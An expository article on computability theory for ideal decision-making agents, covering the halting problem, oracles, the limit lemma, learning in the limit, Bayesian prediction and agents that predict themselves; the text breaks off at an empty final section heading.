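# Agents whose decisions converge only in the limit, and what they can safely compute

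## Halting oracles and guesses that become right in the end

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the results of its choices depend on facts it may not know. Researchers on its foundations often describe ideal agents with unlimited time and memory, so that they can study the quality of reasoning apart from limits on computation. Many of these agents are uncomputable, meaning that no program can implement them, however fast the machine. But uncomputability comes in degrees. For some, but not all, uncomputable agents, an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses at the agent's action that stays at the right one after finitely many revisions. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that classifies problems by what it takes to solve them, provides the tools for distinguishing these cases.

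### Programs and the halting problem

In this theory, a program is a finite text of instructions that takes a whole number as input and runs one step at a time, with no limit on time or memory. It either halts with an output or runs forever. Listing all programs in a fixed order gives each one a number, so one program can take another's number as input. A *universal* program can run any program given its number, much as a computer runs the software installed on it.

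The halting problem asks whether a given program halts on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it halts. If it has not halted after a million steps, it may halt later or run forever. A solution would be a program H that always halts and outputs 1 if program x halts on input y and 0 if it does not.

No such H exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) proves this by supposing that H exists and using it to build a program G. On input x, G runs H to find out whether program x halts on its own number x. If H outputs 1, G loops forever, and if H outputs 0, G halts. G is itself a program, so it has some number j, and we can run G on j. If G halts, then H output 0, which wrongly predicts that G does not halt on j. If G runs forever, then H output 1, which wrongly predicts that G halts on j. This is a diagonal argument, which refutes a supposed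 predictor by building something that checks the prediction and does the opposite.

Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which textbooks usually credit with the result, treats a different form of the problem. Turing considered machines that print binary digits and proved that no machine can decide whether another will keep printing digits forever. From this he derived that no machine can decide whether another ever prints a 0. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, discusses Jack Copeland's 2004 observation that the name "halting problem", and apparently the first statement of the problem, came later.

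### Oracles and the arithmetical hierarchy

In 1939 Turing asked what a machine could do with outside help. He described an "oracle", an unspecified means of solving number problems, and said only that it "cannot be a machine" (quoted in Getachew 2023, *Turing degrees, The Arithmetical Hierarchy and Post's Theorem*). A *halting oracle* is an imagined device that correctly determines, in one step, whether any given program ever stops. An oracle program is an ordinary program with one extra instruction, which sends a question to the oracle and reads back the answer.

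Programs that use a halting oracle have a halting problem of their own, which none of them can solve, because the proof above still works if H and G may both consult the oracle. Solving it takes a stronger oracle, but programs that use the stronger oracle have a still harder halting problem, and so on without end.

Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski found a second way to rank problems in the 1940s, by the logical form of their definitions. It starts from facts that a program can check in a bounded time, such as "program e halts on input n within s steps", and puts quantifiers ("there is", written ∃, and "for all", written ∀) in front of them. A set A of numbers is Σ⁰ₙ if some checkable relation S satisfies

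k ∈ A ⟺ ∃k₁ ∀k₂ ∃k₃ … Qkₙ S(k, k₁, …, kₙ),

with n quantifiers that alternate in kind, so that the last one, Q, is ∃ for odd n and ∀ for even n. A set is Π⁰ₙ if it has a definition of the same shape that begins with ∀, and Δ⁰ₙ if it has definitions of both shapes. This ranking is the arithmetical hierarchy. One question about a program e will do for each of the first three levels:

| Level | Question | Definition |
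|---|---|---|
| Σ⁰₁ | Does e halt on input 0? | ∃s: e halts on 0 within s steps |
| Π⁰₂ | Does e halt on every input? | ∀n ∃s: e halts on n within s steps |
| Σ⁰₃ | Does e halt on all but finitely many inputs? | ∃m ∀n > m ∃s: e halts on n within s steps |

Negating a question swaps "there exists" and "for all". For example, "does e run for ever on input 0?" is Π⁰₁ because it means "for all s, e has not halted within s steps". Each problem in the table is as hard as any at its level, so no equivalent definition would put it at a lower one. Turing's first problem of 1936, whether a machine prints digits for ever, is Π⁰₂ because it means "for every n there is a step by which the machine has printed n digits". This is one level above the halting problem, which is usually named after him.

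Emil Post proved in the 1940s that the two rankings agree. An ordinary program can decide exactly the Δ⁰₁ sets. A program with a halting oracle can decide exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets, a program with the next oracle up can decide exactly the Δ⁰₃ sets, and the pattern continues at every level.

### Exact values, error bounds and bare limits

An agent that weighs probabilities and payoffs must compute real numbers as well as answer yes-or-no questions, and a program cannot print infinitely many decimals and then halt. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four grades of success in computing a function f. In each of the last three, φ(x, k) is a computable function that gives the k-th guess at f(x).

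- f is *computable* if some program, on input x, halts with exactly f(x).
- f is *approximable to a stated precision* (their word is "estimable") if |f(x) − φ(x, k)| < 1/k for every k.
- f is *lower semicomputable* if φ(x, k) ≤ φ(x, k+1) for every k, and φ(x, k) → f(x) as k → ∞.
- f is *limit-computable* if φ(x, k) → f(x) as k → ∞.

Many writers also call functions of the second grade "computable", which is the natural meaning of the word for real numbers. For example, we can compute π to six decimals and know that they are correct. The third grade drops the error bound but requires every guess to be a lower bound on the true value. Every function of the second grade is also of the third, because the largest value of φ(x, i) − 1/i for i up to k is always below f(x), never falls as k grows, and tends to f(x).

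The converse fails. Number the programs from 1, and let Ω be the sum of 2⁻ᵉ over every program e that halts on input 0. If we run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2⁻ᵉ whenever program e halts, the running totals are guesses that converge to Ω from below. But no program can take a desired precision as input and return an approximation of Ω that accurate. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem. To decide whether program e halts, we would wait until the running total was within 2⁻ᵉ of Ω. If e had not halted by then, it never would, because its halting would push the total past Ω.

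At the fourth grade, the guesses may go up and down, with no limit on how far off any one of them is. If the values of f are whole numbers, or actions from a finite list, then converging means that the guesses *settle*, or stop changing after finitely many revisions. If the values are real numbers, the guesses may keep changing forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Guess "never halts", then switch

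The halting problem shows how an uncomputable function can be limit-computable. Let h(e) be 1 if program e halts on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Running e on input 0 for s steps gives the s-th guess, g(e, s), which is 1 if e has halted by then and 0 otherwise.

Suppose program A halts at step 40 and program B never halts. The guesses for A are 0 (doesn't halt) through stage 39 and 1 (halts) from stage 40 on, while the guesses for B are always 0. Both sequences reach the right answer with at most one *mind change*, a revision of an earlier guess. But they are identical through stage 39, and however long a run of zeros lasts, some program produces the same run and then halts at the next step. According to the lecture notes in Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022), the approximation improves with time, but no computable method can tell how accurate it is at any fixed moment.

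In this example a guess of 1 is certain, since a program that has halted stays halted. For some other limit-computable questions, either guess can change later. One such question is whether exactly one of two programs halts. A sensible series of guesses starts at "no", changes to "yes" when one program halts, and returns to "no" if the other halts too. The "yes" is provisional for as long as the second program runs. The function that records the answers is limit-computable but approachable neither from below nor from above.

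### The limit lemma

In 1959, Joseph Shoenfield proved the limit lemma, which states that a function on the whole numbers is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can guess it in this way, if and only if some program with a halting oracle computes it. Dartmouth sets out the short proofs of both directions in full, and Saarland University's *Limit Lemma* gives a version for the proof checker Coq.

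A program with a halting oracle can compute f(n) from a series of guesses g(n, s) that settles on f(n). At each stage s, the program constructs a search through the stages from s onwards that halts if it finds a change of guess. It then asks the oracle whether the search halts. If the answer is yes, the guess will change again, so the program moves on to stage s + 1 and repeats the check. The guesses change only finitely often, so the answer is eventually no. The guess at that stage is final, and the program outputs it and stops.

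Conversely, if an oracle program computes f, we can compute f in the limit by replacing the oracle with the guesser from the previous example. At stage s, we run the program on input n for s steps, answering each oracle query with the stage-s guess, and output 0 if the program has not halted by then. The true computation of f(n) is finite, so it makes only finitely many queries. After some stage, the guesses for all of those queries stay correct, so once s is also large enough for the program to halt, the simulation outputs f(n).

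When f takes real values, the search in the lemma must look for a later guess that differs from the current one by more than a chosen margin, and the oracle program then computes f(x) to a stated precision instead of exactly.

### Two senses of "needs a halting oracle"

The statement "this agent needs a halting oracle" can therefore mean two different things. If the agent's choices are Δ⁰₂ but not computable, an ordinary program still reaches the right answer eventually by revising its guesses, and the agent needs the oracle only to know when the answer is final. If the choices are above Δ⁰₂, even guesses that become right in the end require an oracle.

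No ordinary program can produce guesses that always settle on the right answer to whether a program halts on *every* input. Another diagonal argument proves this, using Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own number. Suppose an ordinary program did produce such guesses g(e, s), which settled as s grew on 1 if program e halts on every input and on 0 if it does not. Let p be the number of a program that, on input n, computes g(p, n), g(p, n+1), g(p, n+2) and so on, and halts at the first 0.

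If the guesses about p settle on 1, then there are no zeros beyond some stage, so p runs forever on every large enough input, and 1 is wrong. If they settle on 0, then a zero turns up however late the search begins, so p halts on every input, and 0 is wrong. The guesses about p therefore either settle on the wrong answer or never settle. An agent with a halting oracle can avoid this by guessing "yes", asking the oracle about inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and switching to "no" at the first input on which the program fails to halt. Its guesses settle after at most one mind change, but every one of them depends on the oracle. Guesses made with a halting oracle fail on the harder Σ⁰₃ problem in the table, which requires the next oracle up.

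Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, a study of Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner, hold that a model of a perfect agent ought to be limit-computable, because that is the highest level of computability an ordinary machine can approach, and an ideal beyond it could not guide practical research. This is a reasonable minimum requirement but a weak one, because limit computability sets no bound on how long the approach takes.

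### How long to wait

A *modulus of convergence* is a function that gives the number of steps after which the guesses are within a given error. For guesses at whole numbers, it is a function m such that g(n, s) = f(n) for every s ≥ m(n). If m is computable, so is f, because one can compute m(n) and then output g(n, m(n)). Turing had already stated the corresponding fact for real numbers, that the limit of a sequence that "converges computably" is computable. A sequence β₁, β₂, … does so if a computable function N gives, for each ε > 0, a point N(ε) beyond which any two terms differ by less than ε. He applied this to π = 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …), where the first omitted term bounds the error.

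By the same fact, a function that is limit-computable but not computable has no computable modulus. The halting guesser is an example, since a computable modulus would make the halting problem solvable. A computable overestimate is also impossible, because any function at least as large as a modulus is itself a modulus. For any computable waiting time, infinitely many programs therefore halt only after it has run out. If there were only finitely many exceptions, a table could list them, and the corrected waiting time would be a computable modulus. So an agent facing an uncomputable choice of this kind will reach the right answer if it waits long enough, but no program can compute a sufficient waiting time for every input.

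### Policies, utilities and Newcomb's problem

In decision theory, a *policy* is a function from histories to actions, where a history is everything the agent has done and observed so far. Wyeth and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the policy gives a probability for each action. Both kinds of policy are functions, so both have a place in the hierarchy. A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and the *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the standard account, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a rational agent takes an action with the highest expected utility.

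Choosing the action with the highest reward can be harder than computing the rewards. Suppose action *a* has reward 0, and action *b* has reward 2⁻ˢ if program e halts at step s and 0 if e never halts. A program can approximate *b*'s reward to any precision by running e for k steps, because if e hasn't halted by then, the reward is less than 2⁻ᵏ. But an agent with the rule "take *b* only if it is strictly better" would take *b* exactly when e halts, so no program can follow the rule for every e. The rule is limit-computable, since a program can guess *a* and change its guess to *b* if e halts. An agent that accepts an ε-optimal action, one whose reward is within ε of the best, needs neither guesses nor an oracle. It can run e for enough steps that 2⁻ᵏ is below ε, then take *b* if e has halted and *a* otherwise.

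Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard test case for agents whose choices someone else predicts. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

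| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Causal decision theorists, who compare actions by what they bring about, recommend taking both boxes because the money is already in place and taking both yields 1,000 more in each column. Evidential decision theorists compare actions by what one should expect on learning that the agent has taken them. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, taking only the opaque box yields 1,000,000p on average, and taking both yields 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). Taking only the opaque box has the higher average whenever p is above 0.5005. At p = 0.99, the averages are 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both.

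The story assumes that the forecast exists before the choice. If the agent is a program and the predictor has only a series of guesses that eventually become right, the predictor must still fill the box at some definite time, based on a guess that later ones may overturn. If the agent can read the forecast and do the opposite, it has the same relation to the predictor as G had to H, and no forecast is correct.

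## Learning in the limit: what finitely many changes of mind can achieve

The limit lemma characterizes the questions on which an ordinary program's guesses can settle, but not how many revisions the program will need. Putnam (1965) studied both in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam called a property of numbers a *trial-and-error predicate* if the answer to whether a number has it is limit-computable. He described such properties as decidable by "empirical" means. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, under the name *limiting recursion*.

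By the limit lemma and Post's theorem, the trial-and-error predicates are exactly the Δ⁰₂ properties. Putnam proved this directly from the quantifier definitions, and one half of his proof gives a guessing procedure that doesn't mention an oracle. If P is Δ⁰₂, then "yes" and "no" can each be defined in the form "there is a witness a such that a checkable relation holds for all b". We list the candidate witnesses in order (0 for "yes", 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 1 for "no", and so on), and at stage s we give the answer that belongs to the first candidate with no counterexample b below s. Only the true answer has a genuine witness. Once every false candidate ahead of the first genuine witness has met a counterexample, the guess is correct and never changes again.

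### Counting the changes

Suppose a program runs forever, listing numbers as it goes, and we want to guess whether it lists exactly one number. We can start with "no", switch to "yes" when a number appears, and switch back to "no" if a different number follows, so two mind changes are always enough.

One change of mind is not enough. Given any guesser, Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program p that runs the guesser on p's own number. Program p lists nothing until the guesser says "no", then lists 0, which makes "yes" correct. It then waits for the guesser to say "yes" and lists 1, which makes "no" correct again. If either guess never comes, p lists nothing more and the guesser never settles on the right answer. Otherwise the guesser has to go from "no" to "yes" and back to "no", which takes two changes of mind.

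Putnam called P a *k-trial predicate*, for a fixed number k, if some guesser settles on the right answer for every input after at most k changes. Call a set *enumerable*, or Σ⁰₁, if a program can list its members. By a second theorem, P is a k-trial predicate for some k if and only if it is a Boolean combination of enumerable sets, meaning that it can be built from finitely many of them with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "lists exactly one number" combines "lists at least one number" with the negation of "lists at least two numbers".

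Both halves of the proof are short. Take a guesser that starts at "no" and changes at most k times. (One that starts at "yes" can print a "no" first, at the cost of one more change.) Let Cᵢ be the set of inputs on which the guess changes at least i times. Each Cᵢ is enumerable, because running the guesser reveals the changes as they happen. The final guess is "yes" exactly when the number of changes is odd, so

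P = (C₁ − C₂) ∪ (C₃ − C₄) ∪ …,

and the union stops once i passes k. Conversely, one can write any Boolean combination of enumerable sets as (A₁ − B₁) ∪ … ∪ (Aₙ − Bₙ), with every Aᵢ and Bᵢ enumerable. The guesser answers "yes" at stage s if, for some i, the input has turned up in Aᵢ by then and not in Bᵢ. Each pair can cause at most two changes, so 2n are enough.

In a note added in 1964, Putnam used a theorem of Hartley Rogers to describe the same class as the questions that a program can decide with a fixed number of queries to a halting oracle, all chosen before any answer comes back. So if an agent's choice depends on n halting questions fixed in advance, an ordinary program can guess the choice with at most n mind changes, because its guess about each question changes at most once.

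Some Δ⁰₂ questions have no such fixed bound. One example is whether an odd number of the programs on a given list halt. For a list of m programs, m changes are enough. But by the recursion theorem, there are lists of m programs that run the guesser on their own list. The first program halts once the guess is "no", the second once the guess has become "yes", the third once it is "no" again, and so on. This forces m changes, so no single k is enough for lists of every length.

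Putnam wanted these theorems for a problem in logic. Andrzej Mostowski had looked for a consistent formula of first-order logic with no model whose relations are Boolean combinations of enumerable relations. Putnam proved that no such formula exists in logic without the identity sign. The proof starts from a model whose relations are Δ⁰₂ and relabels its elements so that each label includes a claimed waiting time. A guesser can trust the claim until a later change of guess refutes it, so a relation among n elements requires at most n mind changes. Even an unreliable hint about the modulus of convergence is therefore enough to bound the number of revisions.

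### Settling on one side only

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, define weaker kinds of success alongside these. A guesser *verifies* a property *in the limit* if its guesses settle on "yes" exactly when the property holds. When the property fails, the guesses may settle on "no" or alternate forever. A guesser *refutes* the property in the limit if its guesses settle on "no" exactly when the property fails, and *decides* it in the limit if it does both. Verification and refutation *with certainty* are stricter because the guesser must announce a verdict that it never takes back.

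Kelly and Schulte apply the same definitions to hypotheses about an endless series of observations, where the guesser reads more and more of the data. They credit Gold and Putnam with showing that each kind of success matches one level of the arithmetical hierarchy in both settings.

| Success | Level | Claim about a program that lists numbers | Claim about an endless series of swans |
|---|---|---|---|
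| Verifiable with certainty | Σ⁰₁ | It lists at least one | At least one is black |
| Refutable with certainty | Π⁰₁ | It lists none | None is black |
| Decidable in the limit | Δ⁰₂ | It lists exactly one | Exactly one is black |
| Verifiable in the limit | Σ⁰₂ | It lists finitely many | Finitely many are black |
| Refutable in the limit | Π⁰₂ | It lists infinitely many | Infinitely many are black |

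An agent can verify in the limit that a program lists only finitely many numbers by guessing "no" whenever a new number appears and "yes" at every other stage. If the list is finite, the agent eventually guesses "yes" forever. If it is infinite, the agent keeps switching between "yes" and "no".

No ordinary guesser always settles on the correct answer to whether a program halts on every input, but the question is refutable in the limit. A guesser can work through the inputs in order, saying "yes" each time the program halts on the next one and "no" while it waits. The guesses settle on "no" if the program fails to halt on some input, and never settle if it halts on all of them. An agent that acted on these guesses would eventually stick to one decision in the first case but keep changing its decision forever in the second.

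### The problem of induction, turned inward

David Hume asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. Bread has always nourished us, but no number of meals proves that the next loaf will. Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Uncomputability* (2004) that uncomputable problems are of the same sort. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* compares "This computation will never halt" with "bread will never cease to nourish". Both can be refuted with certainty but not verified. We can test the first by simulating the computation step by step and the second by observing the world, but we can never finish testing either.

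Kelly proposes that we judge work on uncomputable problems as we judge science, by whether it converges to the truth. Standard Bayesian accounts of rationality, which measure belief by probabilities, assume that an ideal reasoner already knows logical and mathematical facts. Kelly complains on the Carnegie Mellon University faculty page *Kevin Kelly* that these accounts make it excusable not to know whether the sun will rise but a failing not to know whether a computer will halt. He argues that a cursor that has blinked for an hour is no better evidence about the next second than past sunrises are about tomorrow. A reviewer of *Uncomputability* thought that none of this would surprise computability theorists, and Kelly credits Putnam and Gold with the basic idea.

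Convergence as a standard permits any behaviour in the short run, an old objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces to Wesley Salmon. A guesser could say "halts" about every program for the first billion steps and still converge. Learning theorists answer by also counting mind changes. Someone who has seen only black ravens might conjecture that a non-black one exists. If black ravens keep coming, they must eventually switch to "all ravens are black", and they may then see a white raven and have to switch back. Starting from "all ravens are black" requires at most one change. Likewise, a guesser that begins with "never halts" needs at most one change, while one that begins with "halts" may need two. Kelly sees this as a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple answers, that holds for both formal and empirical questions. The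 argument concerns the efficiency of the search and gives no reason to think that the simple answer is probably true.

The analogy holds for methods that must work across a range of cases. For any single program, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, and Kelly and Schulte make the same point about a single fixed series of observations. But someone who asks whether a program halts has its complete text from the start and can sometimes prove the answer. For example, a program whose only instruction is to go back to the beginning will never halt. Eating bread yields no such proof, and only background assumptions about nature could take its place. So the analogy does not show that every belief about a program's future is as insecure as a belief about bread.

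A theory can be easy to test even if its predictions are hard to compute. Suppose a hypothesis says that the n-th observation will be 0 if program n never halts, and otherwise the number of the step at which it halts. No program can derive all these predictions, but a program can test them. If the n-th observation is a positive number s, the tester runs program n for s steps and rejects the hypothesis unless the program halts at exactly step s. If the observation is 0, the tester keeps running program n and rejects the hypothesis if it halts. This refutes the hypothesis with certainty whenever it is false. Kelly and Schulte prove the much stronger result that a program can refute with certainty even some hypothesis that fixes every observation and whose predictions lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Such cases depend on there being infinitely many possible observations at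 each stage. If there are only finitely many, a program can derive all the predictions of any hypothesis that fixes every observation and is refutable in this way.

### Identifying a function from its values

In the problems about programs above, the guesser has the whole question from the start, but Gold also studied learners that receive it in pieces. The learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of an unknown computable function, and after each value it guesses the number of a program. It *identifies f in the limit* if its guesses settle on one program that computes f. It identifies a class of functions if it identifies every function in the class.

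Schubert, in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, reports Gold's two main results, one positive and one negative. The positive result concerns a class of functions with an effective list f₁, f₂, f₃, …, meaning that a single program, which always halts, computes fᵢ(n) from i and n. The learner guesses the first function on the list that agrees with all the values so far. Suppose the list begins with the constant 0, then n, then n², and the true function is n². The learner guesses the constant 0 after seeing the value 0, n after seeing 0, 1, and n² after seeing 0, 1, 4, and then never changes its guess again. In general, each wrong function ahead of the true one differs from it at some value, and the learner rejects that function by the time it sees that value. If the true function is in place j, the learner changes its guess at most j − 1 times. This is the same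 as Putnam's rule, with functions in place of witnesses.

The method does not extend to all computable functions, because they have no effective list. If f₁, f₂, … were such a list, the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable but missing from it. This argument rules out only this method, but Gold proved the stronger result that no computable learner identifies every computable function.

Suppose a learner M identifies every computable function in the limit. We can then build a computable function on which it fails. We start with any finite run of values σ, after which M guesses some program e. Extending σ with 0s forever or with 1s forever gives two different computable functions, so e cannot compute both. M identifies both, so it must abandon e on at least one of them. We can find a point where it does by trying longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s after σ. We add the first run that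 makes M change its guess, then repeat from there. A program can compute the resulting function value by value, but M changes its mind on it infinitely often and so never identifies it.

Some learners succeed on classes that have no effective list. Call an infinite bit sequence *self-describing* if it starts with k zeros and a 1, and program k computes the whole sequence. A learner can wait for the first 1, guess k, and never change its guess. Given any effective list S₁, S₂, … of sequences, the recursion theorem yields a program k that prints k zeros and a 1, then chooses the i-th bit after that 1 to differ from the bit at the same position in Sᵢ. The resulting sequence is self-describing but is not on the list.

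### What an oracle adds

A learner with a halting oracle can identify every computable function by searching through all programs in order. After each new value, it guesses the first program that halts on every input seen so far and whose outputs match the data. It uses the oracle to check that a program halts on those inputs before running it. Without this check, the learner could get stuck on a program that never halts.

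An ordinary program can imitate this learner in the sense of Schubert's nested limits by replacing the oracle with the halting guesser, run for t steps. For each fixed amount of data n, the imitation settles on the oracle learner's guess as t grows, and those guesses settle as n grows. By Gold's theorem, no computable learner can always merge the two limits into a single sequence of guesses that settles.

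Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, proved that identifying every computable function is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a program halts on every input, and that both are strictly easier than the halting problem. One direction of the equivalence is easy to see. Suppose a learner's beliefs about whether each program halts on every input always settle on the right answer. At step n, the learner can guess the first program that it currently believes halts on every input and that has not produced a wrong value within n steps. Every program before the first correct one is eventually ruled out for good. If it fails to halt on some input, the learner permanently stops believing that it always halts, and if it always halts but computes another function, it eventually produces a wrong value.

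The textbook section *Omniscient Oracles* gives Adleman and Blum's result that an oracle lets a learner identify every computable function in the limit if and only if the oracle is *high*. An oracle is high if a program using it can decide in the limit which programs halt on every input. Some high oracles are too weak to solve the halting problem. Some uncomputable oracles do not enlarge the collection of classes that learners can identify.

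### The price for a Bayesian

A learner may need only to predict the next observation, not to name a program that generates the observations. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot studies programs that read the start of a computable series of bits and predict the next bit. Such a predictor *learns* a series if it gives a wrong answer or no answer only finitely many times. No predictor learns every computable series. If one did, we could search for a continuation on which it answers, append the opposite bit, and repeat, which would produce a computable series on which it makes infinitely many mistakes.

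Karlis Podnieks proved in 1975 that a predictor can still reach an error rate of zero on every computable series of bits. After seeing n bits, it runs the programs numbered up to log₂ n in parallel until one outputs those n bits and a next bit, which it takes as its prediction. Each program can cause only one wrong prediction, so the predictor makes at most about 20 in the first million bits. If program N computes the series, the predictor always answers from bit 2ᴺ onwards. On other inputs, it may search forever. Predictors that answer on every input are much weaker, because they can learn all the members of a class only if some effective list includes the whole class.

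A Bayesian starts from a prior, here a probability for every finite run of bits, and updates it on the data. Belot considers priors that give every finite run a positive probability and that a program can approximate to any stated precision. For any computable predictor, one of these priors imitates it exactly. If the predictor answers "0" after k steps of computation, the prior gives the next bit probability ½ + 10⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ of being 0. If it answers "1", the prior gives ½ − 10⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and if it never answers, exactly ½. So whenever the predictor answers, the bit it predicts is the more probable one. As with the reward of 2⁻ˢ for a program that halts at step s, these numbers are easy to approximate, but comparing them is uncomputable.

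Belot proves that powerful learners cannot entirely avoid beliefs this close to ½. Suppose a computable prior eventually gives the true next bit more than ½ on every series in some class, and on each series comes within ε of ½ only finitely often. Belot shows how to compute a threshold between ½ and ½ + ε that the prior's probability for a 0 never equals. A close enough approximation therefore always shows which side of the threshold the probability is on, so a computable predictor can predict 0 when it is above and 1 when it is below. This predictor learns every series in the class, so an effective list covers the class. Hence, if no effective list covers a class, a computable prior that learns all of it must, for every ε, return to within ε of ½ infinitely often on some series in the class, and its confidence cannot tend to 1 on that series.

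To learn all the self-describing series, a computable Bayesian must also give some probability to the data being uncomputable, even if it knows that they come from some program. Suppose it instead gives the computable series a total probability of 1. Its prior then divides all its probability among individual series, and it fails on the self-describing series printed by a certain program k. This program prints k zeros and a 1, then repeatedly searches for a continuation after which the prior gives one bit a probability above ½, and prints that continuation followed by the other bit. Each search succeeds because every finite run of bits begins some series with positive probability, and along that series the prior's confidence in the next bit tends to 1.

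Belot argues that the gap between predictors that always answer and those that need not does not depend on coding tricks such as self-describing series, since Podnieks's predictor reaches an error rate of zero on every computable series and no predictor that always answers does. The near-indifference can also keep an agent from acting on a correct prediction. An agent that stakes one dollar at even odds on a bit to which it gives probability p expects to gain 2p − 1 dollars. When p is within ε of ½, that is less than 2ε, so even a small fee for placing the bet would lead the agent to decline.

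## When an agent that predicts itself settles and when it does not

An agent's prediction of its own choice may change that choice, whereas bets in Belot's setting do not affect the bits. Whether the agent ever settles depends on how it responds to the prediction.

### How a program gets hold of its own text

Several proofs above rely on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own number. The program contains instructions for building a complete copy of itself. It doesn't store the copy directly, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

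Given any two-input program B, we want a program p that, on input n, does what B does on inputs p and n. For any two-input program q, let s(q) be the number of the program that, on input n, runs q on (q, n). An ordinary program can compute s(q), because it only has to write q into a fixed template. Now let d be the number of the program that, on inputs (q, n), runs B on (s(q), n), and let p = s(d). On input n, p runs d on (d, n), which runs B on (s(d), n). Since s(d) is p, this is the same as running B on (p, n).

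In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical*, Case compares p to a program that looks in a mirror. There is no infinite regress because the image is outside the program. John von Neumann's designs for self-reproducing machines have the same structure. Case came to understand Kleene's proof through von Neumann's machines, and he recalls Kleene saying that he had come to understand the machines through the proof.

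### Predictors that give a final answer

Suppose a program P takes the number of any agent that chooses between actions 0 and 1, and always halts with a forecast of the agent's action. Let agent D run P on D's own number and take the action that P does not forecast. D halts because P does, and P's forecast for D is wrong. This is the same argument as the one about G and H, and it applies even if P is the part of D that D uses to predict itself. P cannot avoid this error by simulating D, because D would run P, which would simulate D again, and neither would halt.

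If D makes a series of choices and consults P before each one, P is wrong every time. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a sequence of bits that defeats a predictor in this way need not be complicated. Its shortest program is longer than the shortest program for the predictor by at most a fixed constant.

A predictor that forecasts probabilities can still fail to settle on the right answer. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. At each step, we choose a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½ (or at most 0.6, say, if we can only approximate the probabilities). This produces a computable sequence on which the predictor's probability for the true next bit does not converge to 1.

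Sterkenburg also covers predictors whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. We write 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 passes ½, then write a 0, and repeat. If the predictor learns every computable sequence, the bound eventually passes ½ after each 0, because any finite beginning followed by 1s forever is computable. But then the whole sequence is computable too, and the predictor infinitely often assigns probability above ½ to a 1 just before a 0, so no such predictor can learn every computable sequence.

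### Simulation predicts every agent that settles

From here on, an agent is a program that runs forever and always has a current action, which it may change at any step. An agent settles if it eventually stops changing its action, and the action it keeps is its final action. A predictor is a program that gives a guess P(a, s) about agent a at every stage s, and it may change its guess from one stage to the next.

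The simplest predictor runs an agent a for s steps and guesses its current action. If a settles, the guesses settle on the same final action after the same number of changes. An ordinary program can therefore predict, in the limit, every agent that settles.

An agent can run the simulator on itself, repeatedly reading the latest guess about its own action and responding by a fixed rule. If the rule is "take action 1 whatever the guess", it settles at once. If the rule is "do what the guess says", it keeps its starting action, since a guess of either action leads the agent to take it. If the rule is "do the opposite", it never settles, because it switches actions each time the simulation catches up with its last switch. With more than two actions, let r(x) be the agent's response to a guess of x, and let a be its starting action. The agent settles exactly when the sequence a, r(a), r(r(a)),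 … reaches an action x for which r(x) = x.

Two agents can also keep each other from settling. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, discuss Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If the players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code, they cannot both predict correctly and act in their own interest, because one of them would always want to switch. If they take turns revising their choices in response to each other, they go from heads–heads to heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads and back to heads–heads.

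### A predictor that always settles is sometimes wrong

If an agent never settles, the simulator's guesses about it never settle either. Any predictor that eventually reaches a definite forecast for every agent is wrong about some agent that does settle, even if we accept that its forecasts about agents that keep switching mean little.

To prove this, let P be a predictor whose guesses settle on every agent. By the recursion theorem, there is an agent D that computes P(D, 0), P(D, 1), P(D, 2) and so on, and takes the opposite action after each one. The guesses about D settle, say on 0. D then settles on 1, and P is wrong about it.

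A halting oracle does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a program with the oracle gave one final forecast for every agent. By the limit lemma, an ordinary program could approach those forecasts by guesses that always settle, and D would then settle on an action other than the one forecast for it. So the oracle program is wrong about some ordinary agent that settles, even though that agent has no oracle. If we know in advance that an agent settles, the oracle search from the proof of the limit lemma finds its final action, but the search runs forever on an agent that never settles.

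### Whether an agent settles

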